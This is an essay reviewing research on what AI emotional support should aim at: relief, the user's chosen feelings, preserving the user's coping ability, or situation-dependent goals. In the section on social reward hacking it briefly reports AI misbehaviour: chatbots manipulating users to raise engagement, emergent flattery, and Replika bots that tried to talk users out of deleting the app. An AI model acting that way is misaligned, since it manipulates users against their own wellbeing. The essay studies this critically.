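In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave two reasons for letting adults run their own lives. People usually know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, and choosing one's own way of living is part of living well. The first reason can be tested, and people do make systematic errors in predicting how they will feel. The second is a stronger ethical reason for an assistant to follow the user's choice, because it applies even if the user chooses badly and ends up no happier.

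People disagree about which feelings are worth having, so it seems natural for an assistant to follow the user's choice. In *Feeling Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, a study of Han and Mongolian Chinese participants, some people explained why they held back joy. One thought that modesty helps a person get ahead and pride sets them back. Another didn't want to be too happy about a good grade because they wanted to improve. An assistant that always celebrated good news would work against these people's values, and it would spread one company's idea of a good mood to every country where the company has users.

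A widow may not want anyone to cheer her up in the month after the funeral, because her grief reflects how much the marriage mattered. Someone on the way to a protest about a death in police custody may think calm would be the wrong response to what happened. Each may want the emotion simply because it fits the facts, not as a means to something else. A hedonist could support the widow's grief only if it led to better feelings later or spared her worse ones, which seems to mistake her reason for grieving.

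The argument applies to what people feel, and it has limits when others are at risk. If a man asks an assistant to help him get angrier before he confronts a former partner he has threatened, the danger to her is reason enough to refuse.

### Choosing the feeling and choosing the method

A person can know what they want to feel without knowing how to get there. *Helping to Feel Better or Do Better?* (Pauw, Kirin and Righetti, 2026) examined both questions in couples. In the first study, 993 people in relationships thought of times when they were upset. Half imagined wanting to feel better, and half imagined wanting to get work done. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how helpful seven responses from their partner would be.

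The goal made some difference. Distraction scored 4.76 among people who wanted to feel better and 4.16 among people who wanted to work. Acceptance, which means validating the feelings without trying to change them, scored 5.44 and 5.13. A partner who ignored the feelings scored low in both groups, with 2.07 among people who wanted to feel better and 2.64 among those who wanted to work. These differences were small compared with the differences between responses. Acceptance, reappraisal and help with solving the problem scored highest for both goals.

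The researchers then followed 494 people for a month. Each chose a personal goal that was causing them some distress, most often one about health, and rated their progress and their negative feelings about it at the start and the end. At the end, they also reported how their partner had responded when the goal upset them. Help with solving the problem was the only response that predicted both more progress and fewer negative feelings. Acceptance, which people in the first study had rated highly, predicted neither. Reappraisal and co-rumination, or repeatedly going over the problem together, were associated with more negative feelings.

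This wasn't an experiment, and people who had made progress may have remembered their partners as more helpful. Partners may also have tried harder to reframe things that were going badly. Still, the findings suggest that an assistant should treat a request for a feeling differently from a request for a method. If a user says she wants to be less anxious about her finances and would like sympathy, respecting her goal might mean sympathizing and then offering to go through the bills.

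### Choosing whom to talk to

People also choose whether to share their feelings with an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran three studies of this choice with 1,951 participants. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather share it with a chatbot or with another participant. Between 63% and 76% chose the chatbot, depending on the study. Those who chose it expected much less judgement from it than from a human, and almost as much support. Those who chose the human expected more support from a human and about the same judgement from either.

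In two of the studies, the researchers then randomly assigned people to a human or AI partner, regardless of which they had chosen, and told them which they had. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Each pair exchanged text messages for five minutes, and the human and AI listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. The analysis covered 944 people.

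Among people who had wanted an AI, those who got one found the conversation more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than those who got a human, and were more eager to continue. Among people who had wanted a human, the AI had no significant advantage except in satisfaction. A language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference seems to come from how people received them. This qualifies the earlier findings that AI comfort is at least as good as a stranger's, since most of those experiments gave people no choice.

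The result is weaker evidence that choosing matters in itself. The researchers randomised which partner participants got, but not whether they wanted an AI. People who like chatbots would probably rate one highly even if nobody had asked what they preferred. To isolate the effect of choosing, the researchers would have needed a group with no choice. The human partners were also strangers, so the studies provide little evidence about choosing between a chatbot and someone the user knows, such as a sister.

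Of the people who had talked to an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier experiences influence later choices. The human conversations seem to account for much of the difference. The share choosing an AI rose only from about 68% before the conversation to 70.1% after it in the AI group, but fell from about 62% to 45.5% in the human group. The comparison is rough, because the later question specified that the human would be a stranger and there was no group without a conversation.

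A 28-day study that the researchers ran with OpenAI gives clearer evidence of a move towards AI. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the study, 981 participants answered separate questions about whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human to discuss personal issues, so they could say yes to both.

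| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Compared with the non-personal group, both other groups moved significantly towards AI, but only the personal group moved significantly away from humans. The more often ChatGPT validated a participant's feelings, the more likely that participant was to choose AI at the end, though people who were already growing to like it may have prompted more validation. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but dropped most of them, largely for missing tasks or surveys, so the results come from unusually diligent users. The researchers also recorded only stated preferences and didn't check whether participants called their friends less.

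### When people choose what keeps them unhappy

Depression is a hard case for this view, because some depressed people seem to choose sadness. In *Sad as a Matter of Choice?*, Millgram, Joormann, Huppert and Tamir (2015) compared depressed and non-depressed students in three studies of 61 to 65 people each. In one, students heard sad, neutral and happy music clips and picked one to hear in full. Sixty-two percent of the depressed students chose sad music, compared with 24% of the others. In another, students learned to use reappraisal to strengthen or weaken their reactions to pictures. Depressed students chose to strengthen their reaction to sad pictures 58% of the time, compared with 33% for the others, and the more often they did so, the sadder they became. The depressed students were just as good at reappraisal, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the difference.

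The researchers suggest that depressed people may find sadness familiar or feel they deserve it. Arens and Stangier (*Sad as a Matter of Evidence*, 2020) compared 50 depressed people with 50 controls and likewise concluded that the depressed group sought sadness to confirm their sense of who they were. Depressed students were also more likely than others to distract themselves from pleasant feelings in daily life (PsyPost, *Depressed individuals tend to avoid experiencing positive emotions, study finds*, 2024). In a study of 102 students (Millgram et al., *Motivations for Happiness or Sadness in Depression*, 2019), the depressed students who least wanted happiness had more symptoms months later during exams, even after the researchers accounted for earlier symptoms.

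Yoon, Verona and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Depressed People Prefer Sad Music?*, challenged this reading. They found the same preference for sad clips and asked participants to explain it. Most of the depressed participants who favoured sad music said that it was relaxing, calming or soothing, according to the British Psychological Society. Jonathan Rottenberg, one of the researchers, told the Florida radio station WUSF that these participants felt better after listening to it than before. The happy clips included Offenbach's "Infernal Galop", the can-can tune, which might be tiring for someone who is exhausted. In an essay on the SSC Podcast (2024) that he labels speculative, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that depressed listeners are wrong about this, because other studies found that sad music made them feel worse.

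A two-week study of daily life by Tuck and colleagues gives a further reason for caution. People with more depressive symptoms aimed to feel better just as often as other people, but they found it harder and succeeded less. About 30% of the sample scored above the usual cut-off for depression, but the researchers did not diagnose anyone, so the result may not apply to severe cases.

The preference for sad music seems real, then, but people may often choose it for calm. An assistant could find out by asking what the user hopes the music will do. Even the students who chose sadness did not want it overall. In one of the 2015 studies, depressed students rated their general wish for happiness at 6.36 on a scale from 1 to 7, and their wish for sadness at 2.07. If one of them asked a chatbot for help dwelling on a failure, the request would conflict with their stated wish to be happy.

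### The wish tonight and the considered wish

People without depression can have such conflicts too. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. Someone may want to spend the evening rereading an ex-partner's messages and also wish they didn't want to. Defenders of the autonomy view can say that an assistant should follow the considered wish, the one the person would stand by when calm and well informed. This distinction matters more when emotions are strong, since an angry person may find it hard to see any reason to be less angry.

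Appealing to a user's considered wish can reintroduce paternalism. In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that people who believe in a "real" self with better wishes than the actual person can override the actual person in its name. An assistant that inferred what the widow would want on reflection could decide that she really wants to move on, and cheer her up after all.

A reasonable safeguard is to count only considered wishes that the user has expressed. A user might write on a quiet Sunday, "If I start on about my ex after midnight, tell me to go to bed." On Thursday night, the assistant could remind him of the instruction and ask whether he still means it. He should be able to cancel it, since he may have a good reason to change his mind, such as a message that arrived that evening. If he has left no instruction, the assistant can ask how he thinks he will feel about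 this tomorrow and accept his answer.

### Wishes that the assistant has shaped

Asking users what they want protects them less if the assistant helped to form those wants. Participants in the 28-day study became keener to discuss personal matters with an AI, although they had not asked for this change, and those in the personal group had not chosen the topic. An assistant that did what they wanted would now provide more such conversations, which might strengthen the wish further. This problem is the starting point for work on socioaffective alignment, which asks how an AI should behave when its relationship with the user shapes what the user wants.

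In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), Shi, Fang and two of their co-authors argue that many people never decide to seek comfort from AI. A worker asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who caused it, and gets a warm reply. Next time, the worker may open the chatbot to complain. The researchers expect this habit to be harder to reverse because AI is always available, while friends are sometimes busy or distracted.

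But every source of support shapes people's preferences. People come to confide in a kind colleague, and in the five-minute experiments, talking to a human seems to have made people more willing to talk to humans. If influence alone made a wish suspect, every wish would be suspect. A better test is whether the person would still endorse the wish after learning how it came about. A man who finds he now prefers a chatbot to his brother might be glad to have stopped burdening his brother, or he might be dismayed.

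Users can't apply that test unless they know what is happening. The researchers propose that companies warn new users about possible changes in their preferences, and that a chatbot point out when a conversation has turned from a task to emotional support. They would also stop companies from tying emotional support to measures such as time spent and return visits, limit what a chatbot remembers from earlier emotional conversations, and have it periodically suggest talking to a friend, relative or professional. The warnings fit the autonomy view because they inform people and leave the choice to them. The suggestions and the limit on memory are less neutral because they assume that people should keep confiding in other people. Someone who has thought about it and prefers the chatbot could fairly ask to turn them off.

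### What she wants from tomorrow

In the promotion example, the assistant would acknowledge that the news is rotten and then ask how the user wants to feel in the meeting. Suppose she gives the same target as before, anger of about 5 out of 10, and adds that she wants it to be about 3 tonight so that she can sleep. A film and an early night would take her to 2 tonight and 1 by morning, when she would have persuaded herself that the news doesn't matter. That is one point below her target for tonight and four below her target for the meeting. Spending half an hour preparing two firm questions for the manager might leave her at 4 tonight, one point above her target, and at 5 in the morning, as she wanted. The assistant would therefore suggest preparing the questions, and in the morning it would check whether 5 still seemed right to her.

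She might instead say that she is tired of being angry at this company and wants to let it go. The assistant would then help her do that, even if its designers thought she would regret going into the meeting unprepared. It could mention the meeting once. But she may well say that she has no idea how she wants to feel tomorrow and just feels awful. In that case she has chosen nothing beyond some relief, and the assistant could comfort her for a few minutes before asking again.

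## The view that an assistant should protect the user's own ability

On a third view, emotional support should leave people at least as able to manage their feelings without the assistant as they were before. This ability, their regulatory capacity, includes choosing a suitable way to handle a feeling as well as carrying it out. Suppose the passed-over employee asks the assistant for relief most evenings for a year and gets it each time. The assistant has done what she wanted, and it may also have done well if the aim was to improve her mood. On the third view, it also matters whether she can still manage her feelings as well as before on an evening when she can't reach it.

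"At least as able" is a modest standard. An assistant can meet it without teaching anything, as long as it doesn't take over work the user would have learned from. Some supporters of this view also want assistants to build skill, which takes coaching, and most objections to the view are objections to coaching.

The practical argument for protecting people's ability is that they often have to manage feelings as they arise. The employee can't consult a chatbot while her manager is talking, and a parent can't consult one during an argument with a child. The other argument is that being capable is part of living well, even for someone whose assistant never fails.

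### Three needs and three dilemmas

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) connects both arguments to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what they ought to do. Alignment researchers usually assume that a person has stable goals before using an AI, that the system learns those goals, and that the person's feedback shows whether it is meeting them. Kirk and colleagues point out that a long relationship with an AI can change both the goals and the feedback. Someone who talks to the same assistant every night may come to want more reassurance and to rate it more highly. Socioaffective alignment takes this mutual influence into account.

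If a user's wishes keep changing, designers need some other guide to what is good for the user. Kirk and colleagues use three needs that the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci consider basic to well-being, and match each with a dilemma.

- Competence is the experience of mastering something. Should an AI cater to what users want now, or challenge them when that would help them later?
- Autonomy is the ability to make choices that are authentically one's own. How can people keep it while an AI repeatedly influences their preferences?
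- Relatedness is the experience of belonging and of connection with others. How should people weigh the comfort of an AI companion against their need for other people?

This view differs from the other two mainly over the need for competence. Kirk and colleagues argue that instant help may satisfy this need only shallowly, because competence includes being able to change one's own behaviour and circumstances. They suggest "friction by design", small obstacles that encourage people to try something themselves before turning to the AI. They would also let an assistant use information and sound arguments to help users change their behaviour, if the users want that.

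The list of needs doesn't resolve the dilemmas. A man who relies on an assistant to manage his worries and spends the time he saves learning the piano may end up more competent overall. Anyone who objects to that has to believe that managing feelings matters more than most skills, perhaps because people need it in nearly every part of life.

### Social reward hacking

AI researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend. In one standard example, a cleaning robot rewarded for clearing up mess learns to knock over vases to make more mess. Kirk and colleagues describe a social version, in which an AI uses social and emotional cues to shape what a user wants and believes. This raises its score on a short-term measure, such as conversation length or user ratings, but harms the user's long-term well-being. If people came back more often when they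 felt less able to cope, a chatbot rewarded for return visits could score higher by making them feel that way.

Flattery can emerge without anyone intending it, as a by-product of training a system to win users' approval. Kirk and colleagues also mention chatbots on Replika, a companion app, that tried to talk users out of deleting the app. These examples show how an AI might keep people using it, which is different from making them less capable. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether people's skill at regulating their own emotions grows or shrinks.

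### Help that teaches and then fades

Suppose a man shouts at his teenage son over homework, then tells an assistant that he feels terrible. An assistant that aims to build his skill at regulating his own emotions could respond in five steps.

1. It helps him name the emotion. He decides that he feels more ashamed than angry, which points towards apologising.
2. It invites another interpretation by asking what else might explain the boy's rudeness. He remembers that his son failed a test that day.
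3. It lets him pick what to do. He could apologise now, take a walk first, or write down what he wants to say.
4. It gives him credit for something specific, such as remembering the test.
5. It helps less as he gets better at this. After the next argument it might start by asking what worked last time, and later it might only ask what he has decided.

Yoo, Munoz Lopez and colleagues built a tool for children and adolescents that covers roughly the first three steps (*Generative AI and Creative Mediums for Youth's Emotion Regulation*, 2026). It uses colours, shapes and weather to help a child name a feeling, then produces illustrated stories for two strategies, accepting the feeling and seeing the situation differently. The child picks a strategy, edits the story and picture, and practises a coping exercise, such as breathing along with floating leaves.

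Twenty clinicians tried the tool while imagining they were one of their young clients. They liked the choice and the editing, and an art therapist thought it could help children who freeze in front of a blank page. But they warned that vivid images could trigger trauma or reinforce harmful thoughts, and they had doubts about using it with young people who have depression or paranoia. No children took part, so the study can't show whether children learn anything from it.

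Ordinary chatbots tend to spend little time on the questions in the second step. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025), Scholich, Barr and colleagues gave the same scripted messages to 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots. One script was about a conflict between a girlfriend and parents, and the other was about depression and social anxiety. The table gives averages for each therapist or chatbot.

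| What the replies contained | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to say more about something specific | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words in total | 393 | 1,415 |

The therapists praised the chatbots' empathy but disliked how quickly the chatbots gave advice. One called it "disempowering" to hand clients a list of actions, and another said that people are more likely to believe conclusions they reach themselves. Many expected long-term use to make people dependent. The therapists made an exception for emergencies, and wanted the chatbots to be more directive when the scripted user mentioned suicide.

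The chatbots dated from May 2024, and the researchers didn't measure whether either kind of reply helped anyone. The therapists' opinion also conflicts with the Manchester studies, in which people found messages more helpful when they contained specific suggestions. Both could be right, because a person can welcome a suggestion and still learn little from it about handling the next problem.

Giving credit has risks too. Saracini, Cornejo-Plaza and Cippitani (2025), in *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, warn that people with low self-esteem may take an AI's generic praise as proof of their worth. Their confidence may rise for a while, but they face the next difficulty with no better way of coping. Telling the father that he is a wonderful parent carries this risk, so it is more useful to point out that he remembered the test, because that gives him something he can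 use again.

The last step comes from teaching, where "scaffolding" means temporary support that teachers withdraw, or "fade", as the learner improves. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in 1976, in a study of how a tutor helped young children build a wooden pyramid. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) describes the timing of this withdrawal as difficult for both human teachers and AI. A common rule is to help more after a failure and less after a success. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) presents an AI tutor that gives more or less help depending on what the learner does.

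This is harder with feelings than with algebra. A maths tutor sees every wrong answer, but the assistant hears only about the arguments the father chooses to mention. If he stops writing, he may have learned to keep his temper, given up, or switched to another chatbot. The assistant would have to ask him how things are going and whether he wants less help.

Some potential users like the idea of support that fades over time. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, asked 17 American adults aged 20 to 25 to design support for situations they found relevant. One wanted the AI to "take the training wheels off" gradually, and another thought it should stop answering when the same question kept coming up. However, the researchers had described the learning scenario as one meant to help people need the AI less over time, so the participants were partly agreeing with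 a goal they had been given.

### Boosting and nudging

Public policy researchers make a similar distinction between nudges and boosts. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. A boost improves people's ability to make the choice themselves.

Herzog and Hertwig (2025), in *Boosting*, give the example of teaching people to turn medical percentages into counts. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients at a clinic have sepsis. Eight of those 10 have a certain set of symptoms, and so do 9 of the 90 without it. A patient with the symptoms therefore has an 8 in 17 chance of sepsis, or about 47%. Someone who has learned this method can use it on a different illness next year.

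People's behaviour tends to revert when a nudge ends, whereas the effects of a long-term boost should last. The same distinction applies to emotional support. If an assistant plays quiet music whenever it detects stress in a user's voice, she may be no calmer during a week without the assistant, but if it has taught her a breathing exercise, she can still do it. The exercise is also harder to impose on her than the music, because she has to know about it and agree to try it.

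Herzog and Hertwig consider nudging questionable when people's goals are uncertain or vary, or when the people designing the choices may not have good intentions. Emotional goals vary, even for the same person from one event to the next. A company that earns more when people use its assistant more has mixed motives at best. Boosting therefore looks like the better model for assistants.

Boosting works only for people who have the ability and motivation to learn, and someone in acute distress may have neither. Few researchers have checked whether boosts last. Businesses can also use talk of competence to shift blame onto customers. Herzog and Hertwig note that credit card companies have promoted financial education in schools, which critics see as a way to avoid regulation. An AI company could blame users who depend on its assistant for not learning to cope.

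People can also nudge themselves. Users of an app called one sec choose which other apps they want to use less, and one sec makes them wait a few seconds before opening those apps. After six weeks, users opened the chosen apps 57% less. A user could likewise choose to add friction to an assistant by telling it, "Before you comfort me, ask what I've already tried."

### Lessons nobody asked for

Suppose a woman writes to an assistant on the morning her mother dies, and it asks her to name the emotion and consider another interpretation. That would be cruel, since she isn't grieving because she lacks skill at managing her emotions. Even in milder cases, an assistant that withholds comfort so that users can practise is making them feel worse on purpose, for a benefit that may never come.

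Coaching can also be presumptuous. Adults decide for themselves which skills to acquire, and few people think an accountant should refuse to do a client's taxes until the client has tried. A user might reasonably prefer to put her effort into her work or her children and let an assistant help with her moods. A company that withheld this help for her own good would be choosing how she should develop.

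Coaching may also work worst for the people it is meant to help. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants had to tell a chatbot in advance that she didn't want generic solutions and that advice to get some space would upset her more. Liu and Ishfaq note that people may need a lot of emotional skill to get useful support from a chatbot, although building that skill is supposed to be one of the aims.

Defenders of the view can accept much of this. An assistant can comfort people first and ask before it coaches them. It could keep the bereaved woman company without asking her anything, since an hour of comfort is unlikely to damage anyone's ability to cope. The comparison with accountants also has a weakness, because people often have to handle a quarrel before they could get the kind of expert help they can wait for with a tax return. But this shows only that regulating one's own emotions is a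 useful skill, and a company has no more right to insist on it than on any other useful skill. Assistants should therefore offer coaching and let users decline it.

### Leaning on other people

A further objection is that there is nothing wrong with needing others. According to social baseline theory, the human brain treats the company of supportive people as its normal condition. *Cognitive Processes Unfold in a Social Context* (Gross and Medina-DeVilliers, 2020; this is Elizabeth Gross, not the James Gross of the process model) reviews the evidence. In brain-imaging experiments, people waiting for a mild electric shock had less activity in regions associated with emotion regulation when they held a partner's hand than when they were alone. The theory's explanation is that being alone takes extra effort. If company were an extra thing for the brain to deal with, one might expect more activity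 when a partner was there.

On this account, people normally rely on others to manage their feelings, as they rely on clothes to keep warm, so testing how they manage alone is a poor measure of their ability. It would be strange to call a woman less capable because she phones her sister after every bad day and would struggle if she couldn't.

The imaging results fit the theory but don't establish all of it, because people holding a partner's hand may be less frightened and so have less to regulate. Newer experiments in *Social Physiology* also found that companionship reduces stress. All of this concerns human company, though. *Social baseline theory*, a review of the research, predicts that regulation is easier near familiar and predictable others, and it is unclear whether a chatbot can serve as one. Gross and Medina-DeVilliers report that people with insecure attachment, often because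 early caregivers didn't meet their needs, are less likely to seek support or find it helpful.

The objection does show that "unaided" should mean "without the assistant", not "alone". So the ability worth protecting includes knowing when to call a sister and how to stay friends with her. Shi and colleagues worry that people who turn to AI for support will get less practice at the interpersonal skills close relationships need. An assistant could provide some of this practice. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants had learned from a chatbot how to structure a disagreement with her family and was starting to know it by heart.

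### Music, places and clothes

Some philosophers think that even this revised standard misunderstands how people regulate their feelings. In *Engineering Affect* (2019), Krueger and Osler argue that people have always used things around them to do this, such as music, prayer beads, office lighting or a beer. Piredda, Heersmink and Fasoli (2024), in their *Introduction* to a collection on affectivity and technology, likewise mention choosing clothes to suit a mood. Philosophers call such resources "affective scaffolding", and people can use them for life, whereas a teacher's scaffolding is meant to be temporary.

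Krueger and Osler argue that some ways of regulating emotion depend on continuous input from a person's surroundings, such as music, rather than just on the person internally managing a feeling that the surroundings set off. These ways of regulating emotion wouldn't exist without that input. If so, judging how well someone regulates their emotions without any such support makes as little sense as judging how well a violinist plays without a violin. People aren't generally expected to stop relying on music, so it isn't obvious why an assistant should gradually reduce its help.

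This argument persuasively counters the idea that needing an assistant is a defect in itself. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) similarly holds that seeking emotional support from an AI doesn't by itself imply reliance. It lists signs of a problem, including difficulty disengaging, depending mainly on the AI to regulate one's emotions, letting the AI make important judgements, and putting it ahead of people. A person could talk to an assistant every week for years without showing any of these signs.

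### Support that a company controls

Users have less control over an assistant than over a favourite song. Krueger and Osler think people's usual supports work partly because people trust them and have arranged them to suit themselves. They see online supports as more precarious because they involve other people and algorithms that users may not understand or control. A company can change an assistant overnight, raise its price or shut it down. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of companion-app users who were heartbroken when a company changed its policy on sexual content, distressed during routine maintenance, and grief-stricken when a service closed.

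*Two Kinds of Scaffolding for Emotional Experience* points out that people react emotionally when something disturbs the surroundings that regulate their feelings. Someone who has used one assistant for every upset could be distressed by losing it and would have to cope with that distress without their usual help.

The company behind an assistant may also gain from keeping users dependent. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described AI companions that expressed needs. One companion constantly asked a woman to reassure it of her love. When another user complained of being tired of studying, his companion turned the conversation to its own needs. These were companion apps, so the accounts may not apply to an ordinary assistant. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers, warns that corporate control can turn emotional attachment into technical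 and economic dependence. It proposes letting users control what the chatbot remembers, take their data elsewhere, and get technical and emotional support for leaving.

This reply is limited because friends also move away and die, and nobody concludes that people should do without them. When a source of support might be lost, the sensible response is to have several. If an assistant ran on the user's own computer and no company could alter it, the worries about closure and profit would mostly disappear. She would still need to cope during the meeting, but she wouldn't have to be self-sufficient. The most defensible version of this view is therefore that an assistant should leave people with a good range of ways to cope, including some that work without it.

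### Her own two questions

In the promotion example, the assistant would agree that the news is rotten and let her complain for as long as she liked. It would then ask whether she wanted to think about the meeting or set it aside for the night.

If she wanted to think about it, the assistant would ask what was bothering her most. She might realise that she felt humiliated as well as angry, because her colleagues had heard the news before she did. If the assistant asked what else could explain the decision, she might remember that the colleague had spent two years on the company's largest account. She might still think the process was unfair, and the assistant shouldn't push her towards a kinder interpretation. It would let her choose what to do next. If she chose to prepare questions for the manager, she would write them herself and the assistant would comment on them. It would tell her that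 she had worked out what she needed to know. If a client insulted her a month later and she opened the assistant, it would start by asking what had helped before the meeting.

This would probably leave her in a worse mood tonight than the film would, and her questions might be clumsier than those the assistant could write in seconds. If she said she was too tired, the assistant would comfort her and suggest the film, because she would lose very little skill by taking one evening off. If she had asked only for comfort every evening for months, the assistant would mention the pattern once and ask whether she was happy with it.

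## The view that the aim should change with the situation

Supporters of each of the first three views have had to make exceptions, such as offering plain comfort to a user who can't say what she wants or is too tired to learn. On a fourth view, these exceptions show that no single aim fits every conversation. The assistant should aim at relief in some situations, and at a feeling the user has chosen or a new skill in others. Its designers should decide in advance how it will tell those situations apart.

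### Flexible people

The psychological case for this view comes from research on regulatory flexibility, a person's ability to vary how they handle feelings as circumstances change. In *Regulatory Flexibility*, Bonanno and Burton (2013) criticise the "fallacy of uniform efficacy", the assumption that a given strategy is always healthy or always harmful. They cite an analysis of 306 experimental comparisons by Webb, Miles and Sheeran (2012), in which reappraisal had a small to moderate effect on emotion and strategies that redirect attention had no overall effect. Results differed most clearly between versions of the same strategy. For instance, hiding the outward signs of a feeling generally worked, but trying not to have the feeling generally didn't.

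Bonanno and Burton divide flexibility into three abilities that people use in sequence. Context sensitivity is noticing what a situation demands and which strategy would suit it. Repertoire is having a wide range of strategies. Responsiveness to feedback is noticing whether the chosen strategy works, and changing it if it doesn't. For example, a nurse might see that a frightened patient needs her to look calm, so she hides her irritation and complains to a colleague at lunch. If complaining makes her angrier, she goes for a walk.

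An assistant could do something similar by reading the situation, having more than one kind of reply, and noticing when a reply doesn't help. But Bonanno and Burton are describing flexible people, not flexible helpers, and if the assistant always works out what the situation demands, the user gets less practice at doing so herself. Their research is also about varying strategies, which doesn't by itself show that the aim should vary too.

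### What people can and can't change

The best-known version of that argument concerns how much control a person has over a situation. If they could improve it, feeling better about it may remove their reason to act.

Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013), in *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation*, tested whether the benefit of reappraisal, or seeing a situation in a more positive light, depends on how controllable the situation is. They studied 170 people who had recently been through something stressful. Participants reported their stress and symptoms of depression online. About a week later, they watched a neutral film clip and three sad ones in a laboratory, where the researchers measured how well they could use reappraisal to reduce their sadness. People who were better at reappraisal had fewer symptoms of depression if their stress was uncontrollable, but more if it was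 controllable. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Keeping Emotions in Check May Not Always Benefit Psychological Health*, Troy contrasts a loved one's illness, where reappraisal should help a great deal, with trouble at work over poor performance, where it may make a person less inclined to fix the problem.

The study measured skill in a laboratory, so it couldn't show how people use that skill in daily life. Haines, Gleeson and colleagues, in *The Wisdom to Know the Difference*, therefore followed 74 people aged 18 to 32 for a week. About ten times a day, a phone app asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how much they had reappraised since the last prompt and how much control they had had over events. The researchers then calculated whether each person's reappraisal rose or fell as control increased. People whose reappraisal fell had good "strategy-situation fit", because they saved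 it for things they couldn't change.

People with better fit had lower scores for depression, anxiety, stress and neuroticism. People's overall use of reappraisal was unrelated to any of the six measures of well-being. But the differences in behaviour were tiny. When people with few symptoms of depression felt more in control than usual (by one standard deviation of their own ratings), their reappraisal fell by 1.3 points out of 100, while among people with many symptoms it rose by 1.0. A difference of two or three points on that scale probably doesn't have much effect on anyone's mental health.

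Willroth, Young and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2013 study with 285 adults in the United States in *Preregistered Direct Replication and Extension of "The Wisdom to Know the Difference"*. They found no evidence that fit predicts well-being, even after accounting for the most likely complications. The team included Troy and Mauss, two of the three researchers behind the 2013 study, so the result is unlikely to be due to a lack of sympathy for the idea.

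Studies of daily life also haven't shown a benefit from matching the strategy to the intensity of the emotion. In laboratory experiments, people tend to distract themselves from intense feelings and reappraise mild ones. Wenzel and Rowland, in *Strategy-situation fit as currently operationalized in daily life may not explain variance*, reanalysed twelve studies of daily life with 1,511 participants, mostly psychology undergraduates. People who followed this pattern had no better moods and no fewer symptoms of depression than people who didn't.

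The same two researchers did find fit for another strategy, choosing one's situations. In *Strategy‐Situation Fit of Proactive Emotion Regulation and the Role of Personality* (2025), they reanalysed three weeks of data from 179 adults. After feeling better than usual, people reported more control over which situations they entered, and those who showed this pattern more strongly felt better overall. But participants only rated the statement "I chose which situation to put myself in", which doesn't mention feelings. Someone with a flexible job and some money could agree with it more often, and feel better, without regulating their emotions.

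These results are evidence against simple formulas for matching strategies to situations, but they don't show that one strategy suits everyone. Control and intensity may be the wrong features of a situation to match, or a single rating may be too crude to capture them. The strategy may also need to fit the person. The University of Wuppertal's *New publication* (2025) describes an analysis of 13 studies with 1,798 participants, in which well-being was higher among people who used the strategies they could carry out successfully. The researchers found little evidence of a general skill at managing emotions. An assistant might therefore learn more by asking a user what has worked for her before than by classifying her problem.

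Experiments also provide more direct evidence that feeling better can discourage useful action. Ford and Troy (2019) review studies in which people who used reappraisal to reduce their anger accepted more unfair offers in an economic game, and people who used it to reduce their fear took bigger risks. But players who reject an unfair offer in this kind of game get nothing, so the calmer players may simply have made more money. A passed-over employee might likewise do well to accept a poor explanation from a manager she has to work with. Still, the experiments give an assistant a reason to check whether a user could usefully act on a problem before helping her feel better about it.

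### A procedure in five steps

"It depends on the situation" is too vague to implement or criticise. One way to make it specific is to order the aims and state when the assistant should move from one to the next.

1. Check for danger. If the user or someone else may be at risk of serious harm, the assistant asks about it directly and helps her reach people who can act, as some laws now require of companion chatbots.
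2. Relieve acute distress. If she is too upset to think, the assistant helps her settle before it asks her to decide anything.
3. Ask what she wants. Once she can answer, her choice sets the aim, whether that is calm, useful anger, a plan, or someone to listen.
4. Offer skill when the trouble recurs. If the same kind of upset keeps coming back, the assistant points this out and offers to work on it with her.
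5. Stop when asked. She can end or refuse any of this at any point, and only a risk of serious harm justifies the assistant in raising the matter again against her wishes.

On this view, an assistant should address danger first because a mistake in handling it may be impossible to undo. Even the therapists who disliked chatbots' eagerness to give advice wanted them to be more directive about suicide.

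The argument for offering relief before asking questions is that reinterpreting a problem, known as reappraisal, takes effort and requires a person to keep thinking about it. According to Ford and Troy, reappraisal works less well when a situation is intense. That fits the Japanese forum study, where reappraisal and practical advice had no detectable effect on intense feelings. In two laboratory studies that Ford and Troy describe, between a third and a half of participants felt worse after trying reappraisal than when they had responded naturally.

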